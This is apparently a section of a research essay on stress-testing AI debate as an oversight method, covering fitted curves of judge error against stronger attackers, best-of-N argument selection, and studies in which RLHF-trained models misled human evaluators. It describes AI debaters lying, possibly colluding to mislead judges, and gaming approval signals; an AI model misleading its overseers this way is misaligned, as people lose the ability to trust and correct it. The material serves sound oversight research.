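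### An illustrative extrapolation

One lever is concrete enough for a rough calculation. In the contest with experts, the slowed and shortened AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation and the unrestricted AI about 37, and the unrestricted AI was 4.2 pp more persuasive. Suppose that the number of claims $n$ caused the whole difference and that persuasion grows with its logarithm. The gain over 37 claims would then be

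$$4.2\times\frac{\ln(n/37)}{\ln(37/12)}\ \text{pp}.$$

Another 4.2 pp would take $37\times 37/12\approx 114$ claims. The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per reply over about 6.5 turns, which is about 1,900 words, or 52 per claim. At that rate, 114 claims would fill about 5,900 words. Someone reading 240 words a minute would need roughly 25 minutes, compared with 8 minutes for the present conversations. A further 4.2 pp after that would take about 350 claims and well over an hour of reading.

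The calculation is only illustrative, since nobody varied the number of claims while holding other factors fixed. Reading time also depends on writing style. The restricted AI used only about 29 words per claim, and at that length 114 claims would take 14 minutes to read.

The shape of the curve matters just as much. The average slope in the 2025 experiments was 0.30 pp per extra claim. If the trend were linear, another 4.2 pp would take 14 more claims. But the same slope implies a gain of 7.5 pp between 12 and 37 claims, and the observed gain was 4.2 pp, so a logarithmic curve looks like the better guess.

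Even if the estimate is right, it limits only persuasion by adding more claims. Choosing better claims, or making a misleading argument in a single sentence, would not require the extra reading time. Debate rules can limit the number of claims more tightly than human patience does. Carro and colleagues allowed each debater 300 words in total, enough for about ten claims even at the denser rate. A persuasion trend that depends on the number of claims would largely disappear under such a limit, but one that depends on word choice might not.

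### From average opinions to a judge's worst case

Every point on these curves is an average over people, issues and messages, but the worst-case error rate depends on the best attack that training can find, which may be far from the average. The single-message study gives some idea of how far. Its estimated standard deviation was 3.4 pp between messages, compared with 1.0 pp between models after accounting for size. A message two standard deviations above the average would therefore have an effect 6.8 pp larger. On the size trend, a gain that large would take about 230 times as many parameters.

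Some of this spread must come from garbled messages by the smallest models, so the upper end is probably less extreme than the figure implies. The comparison still matters because training on verdicts selects for unusually effective arguments. Average persuasiveness could stay flat as models scale even if a rare argument nearly always works.

A second problem is that a debater faces an opponent, so a technique that helps a lone persuader may help both sides equally. If each debater doubles the number of claims it makes, the gains could cancel and leave the judge no worse off. They would not cancel if true and relevant facts ran out while the liar could keep inventing more. In one condition, the British researchers told a Llama model to use fabricated information. It made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. This suggests that invention brings little benefit when true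 material is plentiful, as it usually is for a policy question. It is weaker evidence about obscure factual questions on which the liar has nothing true to offer.

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, more persuasive arguments lowered judges' accuracy in consultancy, where only one side argues, but raised it in debate. A steep rise in one-sided persuasion is therefore not enough to predict that debate judges will do worse.

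A plateau in persuasiveness would not be reassuring either, because an obfuscated argument might win debates about technical questions even if it adds nothing to the average opinion shift on policy questions.

The trends are more useful for choosing a red team's attackers, because they indicate that optimising a present model against human responses would gain more than waiting for a somewhat larger one. Liu and colleagues collected 369 verdicts, while the reward model in the British study needed more than 56,000 conversations. At the $4.50 that Liu and colleagues paid per judge, 56,000 verdicts would cost about $250,000, which a large developer could easily afford.

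## Extending a fitted curve to stronger attackers

The persuasion trends describe speakers without opponents and listeners who give no verdict. A researcher could instead measure judges' error rates against a series of increasingly strong attackers and fit a curve to the results. Extending the curve would predict the error rate against an anticipated, stronger attacker that nobody has built.

The horizontal axis can show the attacker's strength, with the same kind of judge throughout, or the gap in strength between attacker and judge. Using the gap is practical because a small model judging a leading model's debates may already face as wide a gap as people will face years from now. But it assumes that a gap of a given size has the same effect on any judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, warns that less capable models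 may follow arguments so badly that their verdicts are very noisy, and that the ways they fall short of stronger models may differ from the ways people fall short of superhuman AI.

### A worked example

Suppose that judges err in 5%, 7% and 10% of debates against attackers of strength 0, 1 and 2, and that the anticipated attacker has strength 6. All these numbers are invented. The best-fitting straight line for the error rate $e$ at strength $s$ is

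$$e(s)=4.83\%+2.5\%\times s,$$

which gives about 20% at strength 6.

A straight line eventually passes 100%, which no error rate can do. The usual alternative is a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 100%. It is a straight line in the log odds, $\ln\frac{e}{1-e}$, and the three measured rates have log odds of −2.94, −2.59 and −2.20. The best fit is

$$\ln\frac{e}{1-e}=-2.95+0.374\,s,$$

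which gives −0.71 at strength 6, or an error rate of 33%.

A third curve, a logistic that levels off at 50%, is just as defensible, because a judge who understands nothing in a debate between two answers can guess and will be wrong half the time.

| | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 6 | Strength 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured (invented) | 5% | 7% | 10% | | |
| Straight line | 4.8% | 7.3% | 9.8% | 20% | 35% |
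| Logistic curve | 5.0% | 7.1% | 10.0% | 33% | 82% |
| Logistic curve levelling off at 50% | 5.0% | 7.1% | 9.9% | 28% | 47% |

The three curves are almost identical where there are data, but at strength 12 only some of them predict that the judge is right most of the time. The 50% limit is also questionable, because misled judges can do worse than chance, as Carro and colleagues' judges did before the debate.

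Sampling error adds to the uncertainty, even if the curve is logistic. With 300 debates at each strength, the 95% interval for the logistic prediction at strength 6 would run from about 9% to 70%. With 3,000 at each strength, it would run from about 23% to 45%. Those 9,000 debates would cost about $40,000 at the price Liu and colleagues paid per judge.

Testing a somewhat stronger attacker would help distinguish the curves far more than running many more debates at the same strengths. The straight line and the ordinary logistic curve differ by less than 0.3 percentage points at strength 1, so telling them apart there would take nearly 40,000 debates. At strength 4 they predict 15% and 19%, so a few hundred debates would be enough.

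### Ratings for judges and debaters

Fitting a curve to attacker strength requires a unit of strength. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses Elo ratings. It treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat it, and gives each model a separate rating for each role, much as Khan and colleagues rated debaters separately for correct and incorrect answers. Under the Elo formula, an overseer rated 400 points below the system it oversees wins about 9% of games.

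Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on which of two chatbots answered better. They expected a model's rating in a game to depend on its general rating $g$ in three stages:

$$E(g)=\begin{cases}E_1 & g\le g_1\\ E_1+\alpha(g-g_1) & g_1<g<g_2\\ E_2 & g\ge g_2\end{cases}$$

Below $g_1$ a model is too weak to play the game at all. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, its skill at the game rises with general ability at a constant rate $\alpha$. Above $g_2$ it plays as well as the game allows. The first test was a simple counting game, in which players count up by one to four at a time and whoever says 21 wins. The ratings roughly followed the three stages and levelled off once models had found the optimal strategy.

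They then studied four games that resemble real oversight. One was debate, in which the overseer was the judge and the opposing system supplied both debaters. The debaters argued over three rounds, and the judge could not see the source article. Thirteen models took part, from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to the version of GPT-4o then in ChatGPT. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, the judges' ratings rose with the models' general ability, while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. Two other question sets gave similar results, and on a fourth both ratings were mostly flat.

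A flat debater line predicts that a human judge of fixed ability will have the same error rate however strong the debaters become. This is the matched-opponent argument expressed as a fitted curve. Because the same model argued both sides, the line doesn't show how a better liar would affect the error rate if the honest debater stayed the same.

Engels and colleagues also extended their lines to a system rated 400 points above its overseer on the general scale. They allowed oversight in several steps, in which a trusted model helps align a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. With the best number of steps, the predicted success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the social deduction game Mafia, 10.0% for detecting hidden flaws in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape attempt.

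The 51.7% for debate is close to what guessing achieves, because a judge who picks a side at random wins 50% of debates. Debate's large apparent lead over the other three games is misleading, since a random player almost never wins those. The 51.7% is also an extrapolation, because the strongest and weakest models on the list were only 274 points apart. The prediction assumes that no rating levels off beyond the data, although levelling off is one of the three stages in the model.

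Each question set in the debates had only 20 questions. A judge who is right on 70% of 20 questions has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and because every pair of models got the same 20, any peculiarity in the questions does not average out across pairs. Engels and colleagues list other limits. They prompted models to deceive but did not train them to. They also assumed that the debaters would really oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge. Finally, they note that some positions may be easier to argue for whether or not they are true.

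### Reversing the curve for a fixed judge

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, fitted a curve to the gap between attacker and target. They measured how often one language model could get another to produce harmful answers, in more than 600 pairings. As a stand-in for strength they used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. If the attacker's score is $a$ and the target's is $t$, the gap is the difference in their log odds:

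$$\delta=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}-\ln\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

For most targets, success followed an S-shaped curve in $\delta$. The median curve was

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=1.73\,\delta-0.79,$$

where $p$ is the attacker's success rate. An attacker and a target that both score 50% have a gap of 0, and the attacker succeeds 31% of the time. If the target improves to 73% while the attacker stays the same, the gap is about −1 and success falls to 7%.

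Panfilov and colleagues had this second situation in mind. They forecast that human red-teamers will become less and less effective because models keep improving and people don't. In a debate, the person is the target, so the same trend works against a developer who relies on human judges. If the target stays at 50% and the attacker improves to 73%, the formula predicts that the attacker's success rate rises from 31% to 72%.

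Those percentages are not forecasts for debate. The targets were models deciding whether to comply with a request, with no honest opponent to help them. A person's score on a multiple-choice test is also weak evidence of how well that person judges an argument. Even for human attackers, the forecast assumes a score of 89.8%, while the strongest attacker in the experiment scored about 62%. The direction of the curve carries over to debate, and perhaps its S-shape does too. If a fixed judge's error rate stays low as attackers get stronger, that could be the flat lower end of an S.

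Extending a fitted curve to attackers stronger than those tested assumes that one number captures an attacker's strength, that stronger attackers use no new kind of strategy, and that the curve keeps its shape.

### One number for strength

Elo ratings assume that skill differences add up. If A beats B 51% of the time and B beats C 99% of the time, the two rating gaps are about 7 and 800 points, so Elo predicts that A beats C slightly more than 99% of the time. In a real game, A might beat C only 51% of the time, perhaps because C copes well with A's style, and then no set of ratings could fit all three win rates. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) shows that Elo can mispredict matches even when, as here, the players have a consistent order, with A better than B and B better than C.

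In some games, players can't be consistently ranked by strength. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their best attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it loses to amateurs. A rating based on its games with people would put it near the bottom of the scale and predict that KataGo would almost always win.

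Wang and colleagues trained this attacker much as one would train a dishonest debater. It played against a copy of KataGo that stayed fixed throughout. The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its parameters. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. A debater trained against human judges would get fewer responses to learn from, but like the attacker, it would learn the weaknesses of one kind of opponent rather than general skill.

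Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own curves. If special training could turn a weak model into a strong attacker, the model's test score would not reflect that. They add that models trained to attack one target have so far often done poorly against newer ones. This limit may not apply to attacks on human judges, who don't change every few months the way models do.

Test scores are also an uncertain guide to how well a target resists attack. Four of the 29 targets, all early Llama models, resisted far better than their scores predicted, probably because of their developer's safety training. Similarly, two judges with equal general ability might differ a good deal in how easily a liar misleads them, and training might make judges more resistant.

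A curve for debate judges should therefore use an attacker's win rate against comparable judges, rather than its general ability, as its measure of strength. Khan and colleagues rate debaters this way, from their wins and losses in debates. But the ratings changed when different models judged the same debates, so ratings from model judges may put attackers in the wrong order for human judges.

### A new kind of strategy

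A smooth curve describes attackers who do more of the same thing or do it better. A new strategy can make the curve useless, as happened with the Go program KataGo. The first attacker that Wang and colleagues trained tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. When KataGo examined just eight positions per move, the attacker's win rate dropped to 15%, or to 88% if the attacker used a form of search that took much more computation. Someone extending that decline would have wrongly concluded that KataGo was safe once it looked well ahead.

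The researchers then blocked the early passing and trained a new attacker, which learned to lure KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. It won 95.7% of games against the repaired KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, and 72% against the unrepaired program searching ten million. The first attacker's results did not indicate that this would happen, because that attacker exploited a different weakness.

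Human experts could learn the second trick and use it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. So finding a strategy can take much more strength than using it. In the invented example, once someone publishes a strategy that an attacker of strength 8 discovered, attackers of strength 2 could use it too. The error rate at strength 2 would then jump from 10% to a much higher figure, although neither the judges nor those attackers' general skill had changed.

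In debate, an attacker may need a certain level of skill before it can build an obfuscated argument that withstands scrutiny. Nobody knows what that level is, or how many other strategies also require a minimum level of skill.

Debate might produce fewer surprises than Wang and colleagues' experiment, because the honest debater can learn to expose the trick during training, whereas KataGo was frozen while the attacker trained. But KataGo had learned by self-play, which left both weaknesses in place, and Wang and colleagues found that further training against the attack did not remove the underlying weakness. Idealised self-play ends at an equilibrium, but even a program as strong as KataGo was evidently still some way from one.

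### The shape of the curve beyond the data

Engels and colleagues' three-stage model allows for sudden changes, but their way of fitting it can only detect changes that have already happened. They choose between versions of the curve with the Akaike information criterion,

$$\mathrm{AIC}=2(k-\ln\hat L),$$

where $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters and $\hat L$ measures how well the curve fits. A lower value is better. Suppose that judges cope until the general rating reaches 1,600 and then fail, while the strongest debater tested has a rating of 1,377. Adding the break at 1,600 costs a parameter and improves the fit by nothing, so the criterion chooses the curve without it. This is sensible statistical practice for describing the data, but it favours curves with no breaks beyond the last data point.

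When Khan and colleagues plotted judge accuracy in consultancy against how often consultants won, they added an unmeasured, theoretical point to their fits at 50% accuracy and a 100% win rate. The experiment's design guarantees this point because consultants defended the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with them would be wrong half the time.

An anchor like this turns part of an extrapolation into interpolation between two known points. Debate has no comparable anchor because judges' accuracy when both debaters play optimally is in dispute. It should approach 100% if Irving and Askell's hypothesis is right, but it could settle near 50% or fall well below that if the hypothesis is wrong.

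Without an anchor, a researcher can at least test the curve by leaving out the strongest attackers, fitting the rest and checking the prediction. Panfilov and colleagues did something similar when they fitted a curve to targets from the Qwen2.5 family and used it to predict success against newer commercial models stronger than any attacker in the study. The predictions matched the results closely. A curve fitted to the Llama 3 family would have predicted lower success rates for the same gaps.

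A test like this supports extrapolation over about the distance it covers. Predicting strength 2 correctly from strengths 0 and 1 is some reason to trust the curve at strength 3, but hardly any to trust it at 6. The test also can't rule out that stronger attackers will use a new strategy, since the attackers left out were available to the researcher all along.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* comes closest to giving a complete curve for a fixed judge, with the amount of training on the horizontal axis. When it solved the test problems itself, the judge got 66.7% right, and the model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook it. A curve fitted to the stretch in which a word-limited critic kept the judge's verdicts stable would have been flat. It would have predicted no deterioration at any amount of training, even though the experiment covered only limited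 training with a judge that was not very far behind the model.

### The threshold model

The best reason to distrust a smooth curve is that debate may work only for judges above some threshold of ability. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debate as improving strong judges and making weak ones worse. A strong judge can follow arguments that the judge could not have thought of, and drops a bias once a debater has exposed it. A weak judge accepts arguments that flatter an existing bias, so debaters learn to supply them.

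Irving and Askell mention a voting theorem in which amplification can turn a small difference in accuracy into a large one. If 101 people vote independently and each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each is right 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time. Debate amplifies through arguments rather than votes, so this is only an analogy, but it shows how debate could lead one judge to mostly right answers and a slightly less able judge to mostly wrong ones.

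The threshold is a property of the judge, while the curves are functions of the attacker's strength. They are connected because stronger debaters amplify the difference between judges on either side of the threshold. Against weak debaters, a judge just above the threshold and a judge just below it should make about the same number of mistakes. As the debaters improve, the first judge should make fewer mistakes and the second more. A test with weak debaters may therefore not show which kind of judge was tested, and a smooth curve fitted to the results would predict something in between.

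Irving and colleagues had already argued from complexity theory that a threshold should exist beyond which only the debaters' ability limits what debate can do. In the conference slides *Safety at OpenAI*, Irving (2019) suggested that people may be close to this threshold. He reasoned that life evolved for about four billion years before people took over the world within some 70,000, which would make sense if people had recently crossed a threshold in reasoning ability and so were still near it.

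That argument is very speculative, and it assumes that building a civilisation and judging debates require the same ability. Irving called the threshold mostly an educated guess. He planned to measure how far people are from it by fitting a theory to experiments and extrapolating, but he reported that his attempts at a theoretical model had not produced a satisfactory one. Without such a model, a researcher has no theoretical reason to prefer one curve over another.

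Irving and Askell describe two ways the threshold model could fail. The region between failure and success could be very wide, in which case a smooth curve would be a reasonable description. Or the threshold could vary between questions, so that even strong judges would fall below it on many of them.

An average curve could look much better than it should if stronger debaters help judges on some questions and mislead them on others. Suppose that judges err on 20% of all questions when the debaters are weak. Stronger debaters cut the error rate to 2% on the nine in ten questions where judges are above the threshold, but raise it to 90% on the rest. The overall error rate falls to 10.8%, so the fitted curve slopes downwards even though judges do far worse on a tenth of the questions. Trained debaters would have a strong incentive to steer debates towards those questions.

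The evidence for a threshold is suggestive but mixed. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people and one strong model improved after reading debates, while small models got worse. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a protocol in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step until they reach a consensus. With the weakest of three judges, the collaborative protocol beat debate by an average of 6.3%. With the two stronger judges, debate did better by 3.7% and 2.8%. A threshold would predict this pattern, but the result comes from a single pair of advisers. The researchers left out a second pair because the judges barely differed with that pair.

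Elasky and colleagues' results fit the simple version of the model less well. Debate failed with two judges who could solve 52% and 59% of their programming problems on their own, and it helped two who could solve only 12.5% and 29% of their logic puzzles. The percentages aren't directly comparable across the two tasks, but Elasky and colleagues found that a judge's raw ability did not predict whether debate would help. If there is a threshold, it may depend more on whether judges check arguments than on how well they solve problems.

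Researchers could look for a threshold among human judges by grouping them before the experiment with tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness. Irving and colleagues cite research from the 1990s in which such tests partly predicted who would let prior beliefs distort their reasoning. The study could then plot each group's error rate against debaters of increasing strength. If the groups' curves stay roughly parallel, extrapolating from them is more defensible. If the curves spread apart as the debaters improve, with some groups making fewer errors and others more, the average curve describes none of the groups, and the forecast depends on which judges a developer would employ.

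## Making the test harder without a stronger attacker

Experimenters who cannot test with the attacker they anticipate can try to compensate by changing other parts of the test. They can weaken the judge, for instance by allowing less time to decide, or give the tested attacker advantages, such as extra attempts or training on judges' past verdicts.

### Judges who know less than the experts

Sandwiching is the usual way to study supervision by people who lack expertise in the task. It uses a model whose ability lies between those of two groups of people. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), when GPT-3 seemed able to give better health advice than strangers on the internet, though presumably not better than doctors. In that example, people without medical expertise try to get reliable advice out of the model without any help from doctors, who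 check the result only at the end. In a debate experiment, the less able group would be the judges, and the experts would supply the correct answers.

If no task puts a model's ability between those of two groups of people, experimenters can handicap able people. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested giving them too little time or withholding relevant facts. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave participants five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, and let them question a chat model that had the whole text. Another group answered specialised exam questions, where their lack of expertise already put them at a disadvantage.

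| | Story questions | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 48.6% | 57.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 66.9% | 65.6% |
| People with the model | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 93.5% | 90.0% |

Encouragingly, people working with the model did better than either alone. The model was a helpful assistant that made honest mistakes, though, so the experiment had a knowledge gap but no attacker. Bowman and colleagues note that debate suits sandwiching well because it gives even a well-behaved model an incentive to mislead.

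Bowman and colleagues also left out two of their ten participants, who scored 84% and 89% without help and so beat the model. Keeping them would have closed the gap the experiment was meant to create. The researchers concede that removing the two made it harder to see cases where the model's help fails.

A later reanalysis makes the result on exam questions look less like supervision. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) found that participants who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages than those who answered wrongly (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and that participants who sent none did best. This suggests that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy can outperform both the person alone and the model alone without catching any of the model's mistakes, and it gives no protection against an adviser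 who is trying to mislead. The story questions showed no such pattern.

### When a handicap is not like a stronger attacker

A handicap can stand in for a stronger attacker only if the judge error rate $e$ depends on nothing but the difference between the attacker's strength $a$ and the judge's strength $j$:

$$e=f(a-j).$$

If the result depends only on the capability gap between attacker and judge, lowering the judge's capability by one point has the same effect as raising the attacker's by one point. Fitted curves with the capability gap on the horizontal axis depend on the same assumption.

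In the invented example from the discussion of those curves, judges err in 5%, 7% and 10% of debates against attackers of strength 0, 1 and 2. Suppose judges with a five-minute limit err in 7% of debates at strength 0. The limit then seems to raise the error rate as much as one step of attacker strength does. If so, judges with the limit should err in 10% of debates at strength 1, which the experimenter can check. If they do, their error rate at strength 2 estimates how often judges without the limit would err at strength 3, against an attacker nobody has built. On the logistic curve, that rate would be about 14%.

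But the check covers only the strategies that present attackers use. A hurried judge's mistakes come mostly from lack of knowledge, and more time would correct many of them. A stronger attacker might find a bias that every judge shares, hurried or not. Both situations could produce an error rate of 20%, but the hurried judge's mistakes would be scattered over questions that need careful reading, while those caused by the stronger attacker would cluster wherever people's intuitions are wrong.

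Recchia and colleagues' main experiment found an error that extra time does not correct. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from the constructed language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer and could then research the question online, after which they were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Half of them also received research guidance from the model, which brought no overall advantage. Because the research strengthened the error, denying these people research time would not have imitated an attacker who exploits this tendency.

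The experiment did not include a debate, and an opponent arguing for the other answer might have changed how participants did their research. Recchia and colleagues say their results provide little evidence about more elaborate protocols.

Experts can share judges' biases. A sandwiching experiment uses the experts' answers as the standard, so if an argument misleads both, the judge's mistake is scored as correct. Questions with independently fixed answers, such as detective stories with a known culprit, avoid this problem.

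Different handicaps may not be interchangeable, since Kenton and colleagues' results differed between judges who could not see the article and judges who had less ability. A handicap can also hurt a judge more than a stronger attacker would, for instance if the judge runs out of time before reaching the honest debater's reply. Handicaps are most useful for measuring how much time and information judges can spare. If judges still do well with a third of the usual time, they are unlikely to fail later for lack of time.

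### Extra attempts

Giving the attacker an advantage doesn't change the judge that the safety argument describes. If the anticipated attacker could have the same advantage, such as extra attempts or training on verdicts, the test attacker is still one that the safety argument covers, and the error rate it causes is still a lower bound on the worst case. But a judge who fails only when the attacker has an advantage that no debater would have in training, such as seeing the honest debater's next speech in advance, might be safe in practice.

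The simplest advantage is to let the attacker write many arguments and use the best. Khan and colleagues did this with sixteen. How much it helps depends on how the quality of the arguments varies. If quality follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $N$ independent arguments has an expected quality of

$$\mu+\sigma m_N,\qquad m_N=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,N\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx,$$

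where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability of a value below $x$. The formula multiplies each value $x$ by the chance that one argument lands there and all the others fall short of it.

The best of 16 attempts averages about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 about 3.2 and the best of a million about 4.9. The first 15 extra attempts gain more than the next 984. In the study of 720 political messages, the standard deviation of effects between messages was 3.4 percentage points. If those effects were normally distributed, the best of 16 messages would move opinions about 6 percentage points more than the average message, and the best of 1,000 about 11 points more.

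The same arithmetic can estimate how many attempts the tested attacker would need to match a stronger one. Suppose the anticipated attacker's average argument is 1.5 standard deviations better than the tested attacker's, with the same spread, and the anticipated attacker picks the best of 16 attempts. The tested attacker would need about 1,100 attempts to match it, roughly 70 times as many. If the gap were 3 standard deviations, it would need more than 600,000.

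These figures also assume that the attacker can tell which argument is best. If its predictions correlate at only 0.5 with the arguments' real effects on judges, the expected gain halves. Choosing from 1,000 arguments would then gain 1.6 standard deviations, slightly less than a perfect choice among 16. Testing every argument on people would give a better signal, but 1,000 arguments with 20 judges each would take 20,000 verdicts, or $90,000 at the $4.50 per verdict that Liu and colleagues paid.

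More attempts won't produce an argument that the attacker has no chance of writing. A normal curve gives every level of argument quality some probability, but a real attacker may never produce certain kinds of argument. For example, a million drafts will not include an obfuscated proof that takes more mathematical skill than the attacker has.

### Forecasting the best of many attempts

Red teams can also estimate what more attempts would find without making them all. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, for language models that receive far more requests in public use than in testing. For each test request, they measured the probability $p$ that the model gives a harmful response. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the researchers used the largest ones in a sample to estimate how large the highest would be in a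 bigger sample.

They convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$. Among the riskiest requests, the share $S(\psi)$ that score above $\psi$ roughly follows

$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b.$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores and extend the line. For a debate judge, a dishonest argument would replace the request, and $p$ would be the share of judges who accept it.

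Suppose that, out of 1,000 arguments, the argument at the top 1% mark fools 10% of judges and the argument at the top 0.1% mark fools 20%. Their scores are −0.83 and −0.48, so each tenfold increase in the number of arguments adds about 0.36. The line predicts that the best in 10,000 would fool about 32% of judges and the best in 100,000 about 46%. A team that tried 1,000 arguments and saw none fool a majority of judges would therefore learn that the same attacker could come close to a majority with 100,000.

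Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts mainly on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological agents. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would be. Their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. A simpler method that assumes normally distributed scores underestimated the true risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs. If arguments behave like these requests, the normal curve in the best-of-$N$ calculation probably understates what the best of many attempts can do.

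They also used the forecasts to choose between a stronger attacking model and a cheaper, weaker one that could make more attempts for the same money. Over 223 comparisons, the forecasts identified the better choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. This rose to 79% when the two choices differed in risk by more than a factor of a hundred. In one example, the weaker model did better than the stronger one with ten times as many requests. So the strongest model isn't always the best choice for a red team with a fixed budget.

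The method has not been tried on human judges, where measuring $p$ is expensive. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each request. A debate experiment with 100 arguments and 100 judges per argument would need 10,000 verdicts, which would cost about $45,000.

The forecasts assume that later attempts come from the same source as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adjust their requests to the model's answers, and they extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. A forecast based on one attacker's arguments therefore covers that attacker making more attempts, but not a cleverer attacker.

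### Past verdicts and mixed teams

An attacker who has seen a judge's past verdicts can tailor arguments to that judge or similar people. A person can look for patterns in the verdicts, or a model can learn to predict them, and its predictions can also help choose between drafts. Personal details about the listener hardly helped in the persuasion experiments, so a record of many judges' responses to many arguments will probably be more useful than a profile of one judge.

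People and models may also do better together than apart, though it is hard to predict when. Recchia and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) of 106 experiments, which found that human-AI teams did worse on average than the person or the model alone, whichever was better. The teams tended to lose performance on decisions and gain it on creating content. They did better than both members when the person was stronger, and usually did worse than the model alone when the model was stronger.

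These findings don't settle whether a red team should pair people with a model. Writing a misleading speech is creating content, which favours pairing them, but models now persuade better than people, which favours using the model alone. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they provide little evidence about current models. The AI coaching tool did little for the elite debaters, but they had to write their own messages without it. A red team could compare people, models and mixed teams on the same debates, and let people in the mixed teams choose from the model's drafts or rewrite them.

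### Training an attacker on human approval

Training can lead an attacker to write arguments that the original model would hardly ever draft. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how such training affects human evaluators. They used standard reinforcement learning methods to train two 7-billion-parameter models, one for questions about stories and one for programming problems, on signals meant to imitate human approval.

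For the story questions they used two such signals. One was a model trained on human judges' verdicts in Khan and colleagues' experiments, and the other was a model trained on users' preferences between chatbots. For programming, a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly check a program by writing two or three simple tests, so the training rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

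Wen and colleagues then showed 45 people outputs from before and after training, without saying which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per story question to decide whether the model's answer was right, and they could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The experiment combined time-limited judges with a trained attacker.

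| Task and training signal | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, past verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. After the models trained on past verdicts, evaluators did worse than a coin toss. Depending on the setting, 71% to 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after this training, so the increase in mistakes was not due to a few gullible people. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the trained models misled people far less often, which suggests the approval signal was the cause.

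Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it truncated the stories so heavily that 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models never saw the stories. The model in training therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and its reward did not favour correct answers over ones that only sounded correct. In the programming task, the code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

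Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the chatbot-preference setting, one of the three. They used a newer model, gave both models the full stories and let the model reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had left it at about 50%. When they went back to the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the other two settings.

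Wen and colleagues reply in the critique's forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates supervisors who have no time to check long texts. This reasonably defends the experiment as a study of poor supervision. But the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and did not mention the shortened inputs, so its error rates don't reliably show what ordinary training does.

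Debaters assigned the wrong answer are more useful for red-teaming. They can't win by being right, however much of the story they can read, so they are in much the same position as a model that never saw the relevant passage. Training a small model in that position made it considerably better at convincing people of wrong answers. The size of the effect will remain uncertain until someone repeats the human evaluations. The evaluators also had no opposing debater to help them.

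*Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a similar pattern with a different model and different tasks. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the evaluators' top rating, while all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured became more common on a simulated marketplace.

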